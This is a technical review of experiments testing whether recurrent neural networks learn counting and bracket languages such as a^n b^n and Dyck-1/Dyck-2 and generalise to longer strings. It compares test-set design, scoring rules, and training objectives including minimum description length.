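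In Dyck-2, weighting can hide errors on short strings too. If a network gives zero probability to a correct symbol in just one of the 1,344 strings of length 10, its score rises by about 0.02%. The mark for zero probabilities would still reveal this error, but not one where the network gave the correct symbol a probability of 0.001. That probability is clearly wrong, even though it adds only about 10 bits of loss.

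The weights depend on the grammar. Under the rules S → (S)S and S → ε, each Dyck-1 string has exactly one derivation, so its probability is a simple product. All strings of the same length have the same probability. Bhattamishra and colleagues instead use the rules S → (S), S → SS and S → ε, which can give a string many derivations. For example, `()()()` can split after the first pair or after the second, and S → SS can also add an S that then becomes empty. A string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its derivations, and strings of the same length can differ in probability. Two researchers using different grammars could therefore get different weighted scores for the same network on the same 65 strings.

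### Which invalid strings does a complete set cover?

These test sets contain only valid strings, but they also test a network on many invalid ones, because the network must rule out the illegal next symbols after every prefix. A complete set up to length 10 therefore covers every prefix that can be completed into a valid string of at most ten symbols.

For Dyck-1 there are 196 of these beginnings, including the empty one and the 65 complete strings. After each, exactly one of the three possible next symbols is illegal. It is `)` if no bracket is open and the end symbol otherwise. A network that rules out `)` at the start of a string therefore rejects every string that begins with `)`, however long it is.

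There are 2,047 strings of up to ten round brackets, of which 65 are valid and 1,982 are invalid. In 1,521 of the invalid strings, a closing bracket has no matching opening bracket, and the complete set of valid strings covers all of these. The other 461 end with brackets still open. The set covers only the 131 of them that can be completed within ten brackets, such as `(()`, which can become `(())`.

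The remaining 330 have too many open brackets to close within the bound. For example, `((((((` has six symbols, but its shortest valid completion has twelve. A network could wrongly put most of its probability on the end symbol after `((((((` and still get a perfect score. To cover every invalid string of up to ten symbols, the test set would have to include all valid strings up to length 20, or 23,714 strings instead of 65.

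Coverage also depends on the score. Categorical accuracy checks illegal symbols directly, while cross-entropy checks them indirectly, because any probability given to an illegal symbol reduces the total left for the legal ones. If a network gives probability 0.5 to an illegal `a` after `aab`, the correct `b` can get at most 0.5, so it contributes at least one bit to the cross-entropy instead of zero. The effect on the weighted score may still be tiny if the string is rare.

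Bhattamishra and colleagues avoided the problem with unfinished strings by having the trained LSTM generate strings, starting from the empty string and following every symbol it predicted as legal. If the network had treated `((((((` as complete, that string would have appeared as an extra one in the output. Up to length 10, the network generated exactly the 1,619 valid Dyck-2 strings, so in effect it correctly sorted all 1,398,101 strings of up to ten symbols over the four bracket symbols.

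A third approach is to label every string over the alphabet as valid or invalid, but this becomes impractical at much shorter lengths. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) applies it to grammars over two symbols, using all 65,528 strings of 3 to 15 symbols. The paper splits these strings between training and testing, so neither set is complete. It also tests strings of length 200, but there are about 10⁶⁰ of those, so it uses a random sample of 100,000 with the same proportions of valid and invalid strings as the full set.

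A uniform random sample of 100,000 strings would be of little use for testing these languages. At length 200, about 1 in 1,800 strings of round brackets is valid, so the sample would include about 56 Dyck-1 strings. For a^n b^n, only one of the roughly 10⁶⁰ strings of that length is valid, and the sample would almost certainly miss it. A classifier that rejected every string would then score 100%. An exhaustive list of valid a^n b^n strings needs only a^100 b^100 at that length, and the network has to make 201 predictions on it.

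## How far beyond their training lengths have recurrent networks got?

Researchers began training recurrent networks on a^n b^n in the 1990s. Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber (2018), in *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages*, report that none of the early designs did well on strings much longer than those in training. One network with a single hidden unit recognised a^n b^n for n below 250, but only with carefully tuned parameters.

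### LSTMs and stacks on a^n b^n

Felix Gers and Jürgen Schmidhuber got much further in 2001 with an LSTM trained on a^n b^n up to n = 30, which was correct up to n = 1,000. In a related paper, *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, they describe LSTMs as the first recurrent networks, to their knowledge, to learn a language that is not context-free, a^n b^n c^n.

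Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, added a trainable stack to a recurrent network (a Stack-RNN). Weiss and colleagues went back to ordinary LSTMs in 2018 and trained a yes-or-no classifier on top of them. Lan and colleagues collected the figures from all three experiments:

| Year | Network | Language | Training strings | Largest n in training | Largest n passed |
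|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | LSTM | a^n b^n | 16,000 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 2001 | LSTM | a^n b^n c^n | 51,000 | 40 | 500 |
| 2015 | Stack-RNN | both | 20 | 19 | 60 |
| 2018 | LSTM | a^n b^n | 100 | 100 | 256 |
| 2018 | LSTM | a^n b^n c^n | 50 | 50 | 100 |

On a^n b^n, the LSTM of 2001 reached 33 times its largest training value, and the LSTM of 2018 less than three times. (Lan and colleagues give 256 both as the last value that the 2018 network passed and as a value where it accepts invalid strings, so the exact breaking point is unclear.)

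The numbers of training strings are not comparable. Only 30 strings have n from 1 to 30, so the figure of 16,000 must include repetitions. Lan and colleagues estimated the figures for 2015 and 2018 by assuming that each training set contained every string once.

Suzgun and colleagues examined how much such results depend on the training data. They trained small LSTMs on 1,000 strings per pass. After each pass, they tested the network on every string of the language in order of length until it had made five errors. They compared four ways of distributing n between 1 and 50, and an even spread worked best on average. When most of the training strings were long, networks sometimes failed on short strings but got many longer ones right, which a test that stopped at the first error would have missed.

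Extra hidden units made the results more stable during training but did not reliably help the networks generalise to longer strings. Starting weights also affected how far the networks generalised. Ten LSTMs trained on a^n b^n c^n with the same settings reached a similar loss but first failed at different lengths.

One of their a^n b^n networks, with 36 hidden units, fails on a^1000 b^1000. Some of its units count up during the a's and down during the b's, so it has a counter of sorts, but it predicts the end symbol after 997 b's, three too early.

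### Dyck-1 up to length 1,000

In Dyck-1 the count can rise and fall many times, rather than once as in a^n b^n. In 2019 Suzgun and colleagues tested whether LSTMs with three hidden units could keep such a count. They trained the networks on 10,000 different strings of 2 to 50 symbols and tested them on 5,000 sampled strings of 52 to 100 symbols. A string counted as correct only if the network gave the right set of legal next symbols at every step. Nine of ten LSTMs got every test string right, and the tenth made one mistake. Suzgun and colleagues concluded that LSTMs "can indeed perform unbounded dynamic counting".

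El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, kept the same task and training lengths but added a test set of 100 sampled strings, each 1,000 symbols long. They trained LSTMs, ReLU networks and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which resemble LSTMs but have no separate memory cell. Each network had a single hidden unit. The table gives averages over ten networks of each kind. For the ReLU networks, these were the best ten of thirty, because many did not learn the task at all.

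| Network | Correct strings, length 52–100 | Average first error, length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | symbol 917 |
| ReLU | 74% | symbol 872 |
| GRU | 92.5% | symbol 473 |

None of the ten LSTMs got any string of length 1,000 right, although all had been almost perfect up to length 100. The only network to get any right was a ReLU network, which got four of the 100 strings. Lan and colleagues list this experiment as having reached length 1,000, which is generous given these results.

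The errors follow from how each network counts. El-Naggar and colleagues tested this with a string of 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones. The LSTMs mostly failed shortly before the end, which suggests that their count had reached zero too early. An LSTM multiplies its memory cell by the forget gate at every step, so the count shrinks slightly unless the gate is exactly 1.

Suppose the gate is 0.9999 and each bracket adds or subtracts exactly 1. After 500 opening brackets the cell holds 487.7 instead of 500, and it returns to zero after about 476 closing brackets, 24 too early. With 25 opening brackets, the deepest nesting possible in training, the cell returns to zero only 0.06 brackets too early. The error grows roughly with the square of the depth, so a flaw that hardly matters on the training strings can make the network fail on much longer ones.

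Most of the ReLU networks failed at the last symbol instead, because their count had not yet come down to zero. A ReLU network only needs the amounts it adds and subtracts to match, not a gate that is exactly 1, and training occasionally gets close to such a match. That may be why the best single network was a ReLU network, even though the LSTMs did better on average.

Training LSTMs for longer does not easily make them generalise to longer strings. Among LSTMs taken from different stages of training, the loss on held-out short strings explained about half of the variation in the length at which they first failed. But this loss fell more and more slowly as training went on, and longer training never produced an LSTM that got a string of length 1,000 right.

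### Adding a stack for Dyck-2

Ordinary LSTMs did far worse on Dyck-2. In 2019 experiments by Suzgun and colleagues, the best of ten LSTMs got 1.46% of the strings of 52 to 100 symbols right. Length was not the main problem, since even within the training lengths no LSTM got more than about 48% of new strings right. By contrast, the LSTMs' median score on long strings was 98% for a shuffle of six Dyck-1 languages, which requires six separate counters but no stack.

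These Dyck-2 networks had only four hidden units. The LSTMs of Bhattamishra and colleagues, which averaged 75% at the same lengths, were the best from a search over configurations.

Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages*, gave recurrent networks an external memory. Their Stack-RNN and Stack-LSTM have a stack that training can adjust. At each step the network computes a weight for pushing and a weight for popping, which add up to 1, and then mixes the two results:

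$$s_t^{(i)} = a_{\text{push}}\, s_{t-1}^{(i-1)} + a_{\text{pop}}\, s_{t-1}^{(i+1)}$$

Here $s_t^{(i)}$ is the item i places below the top at step t. The top item mixes a new value with the item that popping would have exposed. If the push weight is 0.99, the new top is 99% new value and 1% old content. The mixing lets training adjust the weights gradually, but no push or pop is ever exact.

Their third design, the Baby-NTM, simplifies an earlier network called the Neural Turing Machine. The Baby-NTM has a fixed-size memory, and it can rotate the contents as well as remove items from either end.

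All the networks were trained on 5,000 different Dyck-2 strings of up to 50 symbols. The next table shows the percentage of 5,000 sampled strings of 52 to 100 symbols that they got completely right over ten runs.

| Network | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Stack-RNN of Joulin and Mikolov | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| New Stack-RNN | 99.96 | 100 | 100 |
| Stack-LSTM | 2.8 | 98.3 | 100 |
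| Baby-NTM | 0 | 99.9 | 100 |

A network with a stack can learn Dyck-2 well enough to handle strings twice its training length, though only the new Stack-RNN did so in every run. The test doesn't show how much longer the strings could get before these networks failed. The Baby-NTM had 104 memory cells because the longest string had 100 symbols.

### Why the verdicts conflict

Researchers disagree partly because they stopped testing at different lengths. The two Dyck-1 experiments gave nearly identical results for LSTMs up to length 100. One paper stopped there and concluded that LSTMs can count without limit, while the other tested up to length 1,000 and found that they fail.

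The scoring rule can also determine whether a network passes. The 36-unit network that ended a^1000 b^1000 three symbols early got 997 of the 1,000 predictable steps right. Its deterministic accuracy of 99.7% would pass a 99.5% threshold, but it fails any rule that requires every step to be correct.

A classifier's score depends heavily on the choice of invalid strings. Dave and colleagues found that LSTMs averaged 99% on a^n b^n c^n with random invalid strings, but 74% with near misses such as a^(n−1) b^(n+1) c^n. LSTMs with untrained recurrent weights also averaged 74% on the near misses.

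The training signal also differed. Gers and Schmidhuber, like both 2019 papers, gave their networks the full set of legal next symbols at every step. Joulin and Mikolov gave theirs only the symbol that came next, and Weiss and colleagues used strings labelled valid or invalid. A higher figure in one experiment may therefore reflect an easier task or more training data.

### One index for all networks

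Lan and colleagues designed BLISS to put such results on one scale. Its index is the largest b for which a network trained on 1,000/b strings passes a test on the next 1,000 × b. Suppose a network trains on 250 strings sampled from a^n b^n, the longest of which is a^16 b^16. Here b = 4, so the test set contains the next 4,000 strings, from a^17 b^17 to a^4016 b^4016. If the network passes, its index is at least 4. The test set is b² times as large as the training set, or 16 times in this example.

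Lan and colleagues trained on 1,000, 500, 250 and 100 strings, so the only possible scores are 1, 2, 4, 10 and "below 1". Because 10 is the maximum, it doesn't show where a network broke down. A score below 1 could mean a near miss or a complete failure.

They compared LSTMs, Stack-LSTMs and Baby-NTMs with networks trained to minimise description length, which penalises complicated networks as well as bad predictions. In each table cell, the first figure is the index with a margin of 0.005 and the second is with a margin of zero. A dash means an index below 1.

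| Language | LSTM | Stack-LSTM | Baby-NTM | MDL network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 10 / – | 10 / – | 10 / 1 | 10 / 10 |
| a^n b^n c^n | – / – | 2 / – | 10 / – | – / – |
| a^n b^n c^n d^n | – / – | 1 / – | 4 / – | – / – |
| Addition language | – / – | 10 / – | 4 / – | 4 / 4 |
| Dyck-1 | – / – | – / – | – / – | 2 / 2 |
| Dyck-2 | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / – |

On a^n b^n, all four networks get the top score of 1 with the lenient margin, but only the MDL network does with the strict one. A network that predicts only b's would also pass with the lenient margin, so that result is weak evidence. With the strict margin, the LSTM and the Stack-LSTM score below 1 because, even after 1,000 training strings, they make at least one mistake on the next 1,000.

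The lenient scores on a^n b^n c^n are just as easy to get. A network that always repeats the last symbol makes two mistakes per string, at the first c and at the end. With 1,000 training strings, it would get about 99.8% of the predictable steps in the test set right, which is enough to pass if the margin applies to all steps together, as Lan and colleagues describe it. The LSTM and the MDL network failed this test, so they made more mistakes than a network that doesn't count.

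The addition language is a harder test because its test strings are shorter, so a network that only repeats c's would get at least 0.7% of the predictable steps wrong and fail. The Stack-LSTM's score of 10 therefore shows that it often, but not always, ended strings at the right point.

Only the MDL network scores on Dyck-1, and an index of 2 there covers almost no strings longer than those in training. A softmax network cannot pass a Dyck test under the strict rule, but the other three networks failed Dyck-1 even with the lenient margin, so the strict rule does not explain their failure. No network reached the criterion on Dyck-2.

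The MDL network's best result is on a^n b^n, which it learned from 100 strings with n up to 20, using one hidden ReLU unit as its counter. Lan and colleagues tested it beyond the benchmark and found no error up to n = 35,000, where they stopped because the test took too long. They did not prove that this network is correct for every n, although they had argued this for earlier MDL networks that could use step functions.

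They suggest that the MDL network failed on the other languages because the architecture search did not find the best network. In earlier work, they had built networks by hand that scored better on the MDL objective than any the search had found.

### How fair is the comparison?

Each score is based on few runs. Lan and colleagues ran every setting of the LSTM, Stack-LSTM and Baby-NTM with three random seeds, but ran the MDL search only once per setting because it took longer. They also used a single seed to draw the training strings, so a different sample could have changed some scores.

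The search effort was also uneven. The search covered 21 combinations of settings for the LSTM, four for the Stack-LSTM and two for the Baby-NTM. The MDL networks came from an evolutionary algorithm that ran a population of 500 networks for up to 25,000 generations and could change their architecture as well as their weights. Some of the advantage on a^n b^n may therefore come from the search rather than the MDL objective.

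Lan and colleagues also replaced the memory networks' original outputs with probabilities and trained the networks only on the symbol that came next. They used at most 1,000 training strings, compared with 5,000 in the original Dyck-2 experiments. Any of these changes could explain why the Stack-LSTM and Baby-NTM failed on Dyck-2 in BLISS after mostly succeeding in 2019. The comparison did not include the better Stack-RNN.

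The two memory networks had 2,050 memory cells during testing. That is enough for an index of 2 on a^n b^n, where n runs to a little over 2,000. For an index of 10, n runs to 10,020, so a network that stores one item for every a would run out of space. This limit made the strict score of 10 harder for these networks to reach, whatever they had learned. It does not explain why the Stack-LSTM failed at an index of 1, where its memory was large enough.

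### Recurrent designs of 2026

Two newer designs were also trained on strings of at most 40 symbols. Both have been tested on Dyck languages with limited nesting, which a machine with fixed memory can handle, so neither result shows that the network can count without limit or implement a full stack.

An ordinary recurrent network updates its state once per symbol. In *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026) built a network that updates its state five times per symbol, using the same weights each time. They trained it on 10,000 random strings from a Dyck language with 30 bracket types and at most five levels of nesting. For each symbol, the network had to output the closing bracket that matches the most recent open one, or a star if no bracket was open. About 80% of its outputs were correct on strings of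 100,000 symbols, 2,500 times the longest training length.

The long test strings follow a fixed pattern. Each starts with a few random opening brackets and then opens and closes one pair over and over, as in `[()()()`, where the correct answers alternate between `)` and `]`. A network can predict `)` from the latest symbol alone, but to predict `]` it must remember a bracket from the start of the string. If it forgets that bracket, it still scores about 50%. A score of 80% therefore means it gets about 60% of the harder answers right, assuming it gets all the easy ones.

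At that rate, the network makes about 20,000 mistakes per string, so it would fail any test that requires whole strings to be correct. Takashiro and colleagues also chose the learning rate by accuracy on random strings of 1,280 to 2,560 symbols, which are longer than any the network trained on.

Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, reduce the number of steps instead. Their network combines neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, using the same learned operation each round until one vector is left. A string of 40 symbols takes six rounds and a string of 500 takes nine, so errors can build up over only three extra rounds, compared with 460 extra steps in an ordinary recurrent network.

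For this to work, the operation must give the same result however the string is divided. Dyck-1 allows such an operation because any piece of a string can be summarised by its unmatched closing and opening brackets. When two pieces are joined, unmatched opening brackets in the left piece cancel unmatched closing brackets in the right piece. If nesting depth is limited, the summary must also record the piece's maximum depth.

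Pert and colleagues trained classifiers on lengths 1 to 40 and tested them on 512 sampled strings for each length from 41 to 500. The table gives average accuracy over three seeds on Dyck-1 with different depth limits.

| Depth limit | Simple recurrent network | LSTM | Log-depth network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 95.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 97.1% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 99.2% | 89.0% | 98.1% |
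| 12 | 92.7% | 82.1% | 96.0% |

The log-depth network is more consistent than the LSTM at the higher limits, but not perfect. The simple recurrent network does slightly better at a limit of 8, but Pert and colleagues used only three seeds and found that this difference was not statistically significant.

They trace the remaining errors to gaps in the training data. At a depth limit of 6, many combinations of pieces that are common in strings of about 500 symbols hardly ever occur in strings of up to 40. When they raised the maximum training length to 60, the log-depth network scored 100% at the same depth limit. With training strings of up to 100 symbols, it scored at least 99.9% at depth limits of 8 and 12.

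## Why does training miss exact solutions that the network can represent?

Most of the recurrent networks in the last section learned to count only approximately and miscounted longer strings. The golden LSTM that Lan and colleagues built by hand for a^n b^n counts exactly, so the architecture is not the obstacle. They attribute the failure to the training objective, the quantity that training minimises, and argue that a better search or more data would not have helped.

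### An LSTM that counts exactly

The golden network has a memory cell with three entries. One is the counter, and the other two hold a constant 1, which the network stores when it reads the start marker.

The count is exact only if the forget gate and the input gate are both exactly 1. Each gate's value is computed with the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. An input of 9.2, for example, gives 0.9999. The golden network sets the input to 127, which gives a value that differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁵⁵. The computer's number format can't represent a value that close to 1, so the gate rounds to exactly 1. Lan and colleagues call such a gate saturated.

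The new content comes from tanh, which the network saturates in the same way. The tanh input is +127 for an a and −127 for a b, so each a adds 1 and each b subtracts 1.

An output gate then selects one memory entry according to the symbol just read. The selected entry passes through tanh into the hidden vector, and the other two become zero. For `aabb`, the network goes through these steps:

| Symbol read | Count | Hidden vector | Prediction |
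|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | (0.76, 0, 0) | a 0.7, end 0.3 |
| a | 1 | (0, 0.76, 0) | a 0.7, b 0.3 |
| a | 2 | (0, 0.76, 0) | a 0.7, b 0.3 |
| b | 1 | (0, 0, 0.76) | b |
| b | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | end |

The value 0.76 is tanh(1). A final layer turns each hidden vector into probabilities. When the count returns to zero after a b, the whole hidden vector is zero, so the layer's output depends only on its constant terms. Lan and colleagues therefore set those terms so that the layer predicts the end symbol.

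The switch is equally sharp at every length. One symbol before the end the count is 1, and at the end it is 0, whether n is 2 or 1,000. (The probabilities are very slightly off, because the construction adds 1/16,383 to each target to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.)

### What training finds instead

The trained LSTMs also had three memory entries. Lan and colleagues varied the size of the training set (500 to 10,000 strings), the starting weights, the penalty on large weights, the rate of dropout (switching off random units during training) and the rule for stopping early. With five random seeds, this made 3,360 runs.

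They chose the network with the lowest loss on a validation set containing every string from n = 22 to n = 71, weighted by probability. This network, which they trained without dropout or a penalty on its weights, first fails at n = 73 and has a deterministic accuracy of 77.3% on all strings up to n = 1,500.

That figure is lower than the 99.87% that the b-only network would score on the same strings. The trained network counts, but on long strings its count becomes wrong well before the end, and it then gets many steps wrong in each string.

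One of the three entries in its memory rises during the a's and falls during the b's, but it drops slightly below zero before the string ends. Lan and colleagues describe the count as leaking. They could not tell what the other two entries contribute.

A very small leak would be enough to make the network fail on longer strings. As in Dyck-1, the error grows with the square of the depth. For a forget gate of 1 − δ, it is about δn² symbols. With a gate of 0.9999, the error reaches about half a symbol at n = 73, and the network can confuse the last b with the one before it. The longest training string has n = 21, where the error is 0.04 of a symbol and the network can still predict every symbol correctly.

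The training loss therefore barely distinguishes the two networks. Both have a cross-entropy of 0.358 nats (about 0.52 bits) per prediction. The best network from runs without early stopping, dropout or a penalty reached 0.357, slightly below the golden network's loss, but its test accuracy was only 65.0%.

A network can get a lower cross-entropy than the golden network on the training data because a finite sample never matches the grammar's probabilities exactly. If only one training string has 21 a's and none has more, the 21st a is followed by b every time it appears in training. The golden network gives that b a probability of 0.3. A network that gives it a probability of 1 saves 1.74 bits on the string, but it has learned an accident of the sample. Minimising cross-entropy favours this kind of mistake, and the best network came from a run that stopped before it had minimised its objective.

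According to Lan and colleagues, El-Naggar and co-workers proved a related result for simple ReLU networks in 2023. They worked out exactly which weights make such a network count correctly, and showed that these weights do not minimise cross-entropy or mean squared error.

### Penalising large weights

The usual remedy for fitting accidents is regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda \cdot \text{penalty}$$

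L1 penalises the sum of the absolute weights and L2 the sum of their squares. The strength λ sets how much the penalty counts. Both penalties are meant to keep the network simple, but they are larger for the golden network than for the leaking one. The golden network's absolute weights add up to about 2,500, nearly all of it from the large weights that saturate the gates, while the trained network's add up to about 163.

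Lan and colleagues also changed the golden network's weights along two random directions, calculated the loss at 51 × 51 points, and tested the network with the lowest loss. With L1 regularisation, that network's accuracy was 100% at λ = 0.1, 96.2% at 0.5 and 0% at 1.0. With L2, it was 99.87% at all three values of λ, the same as a network that never predicts the end symbol.

The equations show why a penalty would move the golden network away from its solution. Once a gate is saturated, a small change in its weights does not affect its output, so only the penalty influences how those weights are updated. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, would shrink them until the gate leaked enough to cause errors on the training strings. Because those strings are short, the leak would by then be far too large for long ones.

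This comparison makes L1 and L2 look worse than it needs to, because weights of about 17 would already saturate the gates in 32-bit arithmetic. Using them would reduce the golden network's sum of absolute weights to about 420, which is still well above 163.

The penalties were also very strong. A network whose weights are all zero assigns equal probability to all three symbols, so its loss is 1.10 with no penalty. With L1 at λ = 0.1, the weakest setting, the best loss is 16.7 near the trained network and 250 near the golden one, both far worse than the loss of the all-zero network, which has learned nothing. A weaker penalty would be a fairer test of L1 in general, but the golden network would still have a higher loss than the trained one, because their cross-entropies are almost equal.

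### Measuring simplicity in bits

The minimum description length principle (MDL) measures simplicity differently. Imagine sending the training data to someone who does not have it. One option is to send a model H first and then the data D, encoded with the model's predictions. MDL chooses the model for which the whole message is shortest:

$$|H| + |D:H|$$

|H| is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and |D:H| is the number needed for the data once the receiver has the model. A model that is too simple makes the data expensive to send, while a model that memorises accidents is itself expensive.

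To count the bits in a network, Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction. They encode a whole number as a row of 1s, one for each of its binary digits, then a 0, then the binary digits themselves. The row of 1s lets the receiver know where the number ends. The weight +2/5 becomes:

- 1 for the plus sign
- 11010 for 2
- 1110101 for 5

That is 13 bits. The same rule gives very different costs from L1 and L2:

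| Weight | L1 penalty | L2 penalty | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 127 | 127 | 16,129 | 19 |
| 0.377 (377/1000) | 0.377 | 0.142 | 41 |

A weight of 127 is large but easy to describe. A weight of 0.377 is small, but someone has to specify three decimal places.

In principle a small number can hold an unlimited amount of information. Lan and colleagues give the example of a stack of 0s and 1s stored as a single fraction:

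$$\sum_i \frac{2w_i + 1}{4^i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the i-th item from the top. The stack 1, 0, 1 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. A value of at least 3/4 means the top item is 1, and a value below 1/2 means it is 0. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 3 removes the top 1 and leaves 7/16, the code for 0, 1. A stack of 20 items needs about 165 bits as a fraction, but its value is below 1, so its L1 penalty would be smaller than that of a weight of 1. The original construction stored such numbers in a network's activations rather than its weights, and Lan and colleagues doubt that gradient descent would find weights like these. A less extreme example would be a weight tuned to an accidental frequency in the sample.

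Suppose one weight directly set the probability of ending the run of a's. The grammar's value is 0.30, but the frequency in the sample happens to be 0.31. Encoding the weight as 3/10 takes 15 bits, and encoding it as 31/100 takes 27. On a sample of 950 strings, using 0.31 would shorten the encoding of the data by only about one bit, so 0.30 would give the shorter total. With roughly ten times as much data and the same frequency, 0.31 would give the shorter total, but that frequency would then be much less likely to be due to chance.

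MDL reverses the ranking of the two a^n b^n networks. The best score near the golden network is about 3,920, compared with 5,880 near the trained one. Their cross-entropies are nearly the same, so almost all of the difference comes from the weights.

The size of this gap depends on how one encodes the trained network. Its weights are long decimals, which Lan and colleagues replaced with the nearest fractions with denominators up to 1,000. A limit of 100 would save about 13 bits per weight. If the network still worked after this rounding, the savings over its 108 weights would lower its score by around 1,400, and most of the gap would disappear. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a code that describes the weights explicitly has to fix their precision, and that this choice affects the balance between model and data.

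The prequential code is an alternative that never describes the weights. The sender and receiver train identical networks on the data sent so far and use them to encode and decode the next batch. The number of extra bits this takes, compared with using the final network throughout, measures the model's complexity. On two standard image datasets, this measure had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance. The experiments did not include formal languages or tests on longer inputs.

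The golden network has the lowest MDL score in its neighbourhood. This is weak evidence, because almost any change to a round number makes its encoding much longer. Changing a weight from 127 to 127.001, for example, increases its encoding from 19 bits to 57. A network with simple weights and wrong predictions would probably also score lower than its neighbours. The comparison between the golden and trained networks is more informative, although Lan and colleagues designed the golden network with the encoding in mind. For example, they chose 127 over 128 because it has one fewer binary digit.

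### Starting from a perfect network

Abudy and colleagues tested the objectives by running searches in three experiments on six languages, including a^n b^n, both Dyck languages, arithmetic syntax and a small artificial fragment of English called Toy English. They started each search from a golden network and checked whether the search kept it under the objective.

*Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work, explains why starting the search from a perfect solution helps identify the cause of failure. When a search from random weights fails, either the objective or the search could be at fault. But if the search leaves a perfect solution for a worse network that scores better on the objective, the search is working and the objective is wrong.

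With L1, L2 or no penalty, gradient descent moved the weights away from the golden values, and the resulting networks were only approximately right. Their errors on the exhaustive test sets could be small, as they were for the L1 network on a^n b^n described earlier. MDL generally kept the networks at or near the optimum.

There were two exceptions. On Dyck-2, the search with MDL replaced the golden network with one that did slightly worse on the test. On Toy English, the network it chose gave zero probability to a correct symbol. Both can happen under MDL because a network can save bits by dropping part of the rule that the training strings seldom or never use, and errors on strings outside the training data don't add to the score.

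Abudy and colleagues used a single random seed, which matters more for some of their conclusions than for others. One worse network with a better L1 score is enough to prove that the golden network is not the optimum of L1. A run that keeps the golden network under MDL proves much less, because another seed might have found a network with errors and a better score.

These experiments also provide little evidence about whether MDL helps a search discover a solution. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), in which Lan, Geyer and colleagues introduced the fraction code for weights, provides separate evidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm that began with random networks, made random changes to them and kept those with the best MDL scores. With three seeds, it found networks that were exactly right on a^n b^n, a^n b^n c^n and the addition language, among others,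 and the paper proves that these networks are correct for strings of any length.

The same method failed on Dyck-2, which the paper attributes to the search. That explanation is incomplete, because when Abudy and colleagues later supplied a perfect Dyck-2 network, an imperfect one scored better under MDL. A shorter perfect network that scores better than both might exist, since nobody has shown that the hand-built networks are as small as possible. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* also notes that MDL can overfit.

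### Is the search or the data to blame?

Gradient descent could miss an exact counter even if the objective were right. The sigmoid flattens as it approaches 1, so the gradient for closing a leak shrinks along with the leak. Under plain gradient descent, reducing the leak to a tenth takes about ten times as many steps, even if the benefit per unit of leak stays the same. The length at which the network fails is inversely proportional to the square root of the leak, so doubling that length takes about four times as many steps. This fits the slowing progress that El-Naggar and colleagues saw when they trained LSTMs for longer. Lan and colleagues used Adam, which takes larger steps where gradients are small, so their runs may have been less slow.

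Starting weights also matter, since Suzgun and colleagues found that LSTMs with identical settings first failed at different lengths. Lan and colleagues tried only five seeds per setting and chose the best run by a validation loss to which long strings contributed almost nothing, so another of the 3,360 networks may have stayed correct on longer strings.

More data in their experiment made the longest strings only slightly longer. A thousand strings from this grammar typically reach n = 21, and ten thousand reach n = 27. Their grid therefore cannot rule out that training on long strings would help. By the δn² rule, a gate of 0.9999 ends strings about four symbols too early at n = 200, which would clearly raise the training loss. Training on longer strings would therefore shrink the leak, though a smaller leak would still cause a failure at some greater length.

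MDL also needs long enough training strings. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* with 0^n 1^n, which is a^n b^n with different symbols. Suppose the training set contains every string of 0s and 1s up to length 4, each labelled valid or invalid. The only valid strings are `01` and `0011`. A model that lists those two gets every label right and may well be shorter than one that can compare two counts. MDL would then select the list, which rejects every longer valid string. As the training strings get longer, the list has to grow while the counting rule stays the same size, so at some length the rule becomes the shorter description.

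Yang, Li and colleagues also give the standard guarantee for MDL. If a learner picks the shortest rule that fits n random examples without error, then with probability 1 − ε its error rate on new examples is at most

$$\frac{|f^*| \ln 2 + \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n}$$

where |f*| is the length of the true rule in bits. For a rule of 100 bits and 1,000 examples, the bound is 7.2% with 95% confidence. But this is an error rate on examples from the same distribution as the training data. Under the a^n b^n grammar, strings with n above 21 make up about 0.04% of the total. A rule could get all of them wrong and easily stay within the bound.

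### Description length for transformers

Gradient descent cannot directly minimise the length of the fraction code, because the length jumps up and down from one fraction to the next and has no useful slope. An evolutionary search does not need a slope, but it is practical only for small networks. L1 and L2 are smooth, which is one reason people use them as substitutes.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, looked for a description length that gradient descent can minimise, that works for transformers and that captures any kind of regularity. The fraction code encodes each weight separately, so it uses bits for each of the golden LSTM's roughly 80 zeros. It also gives a larger network a longer description, even if that network computes the same simple function.

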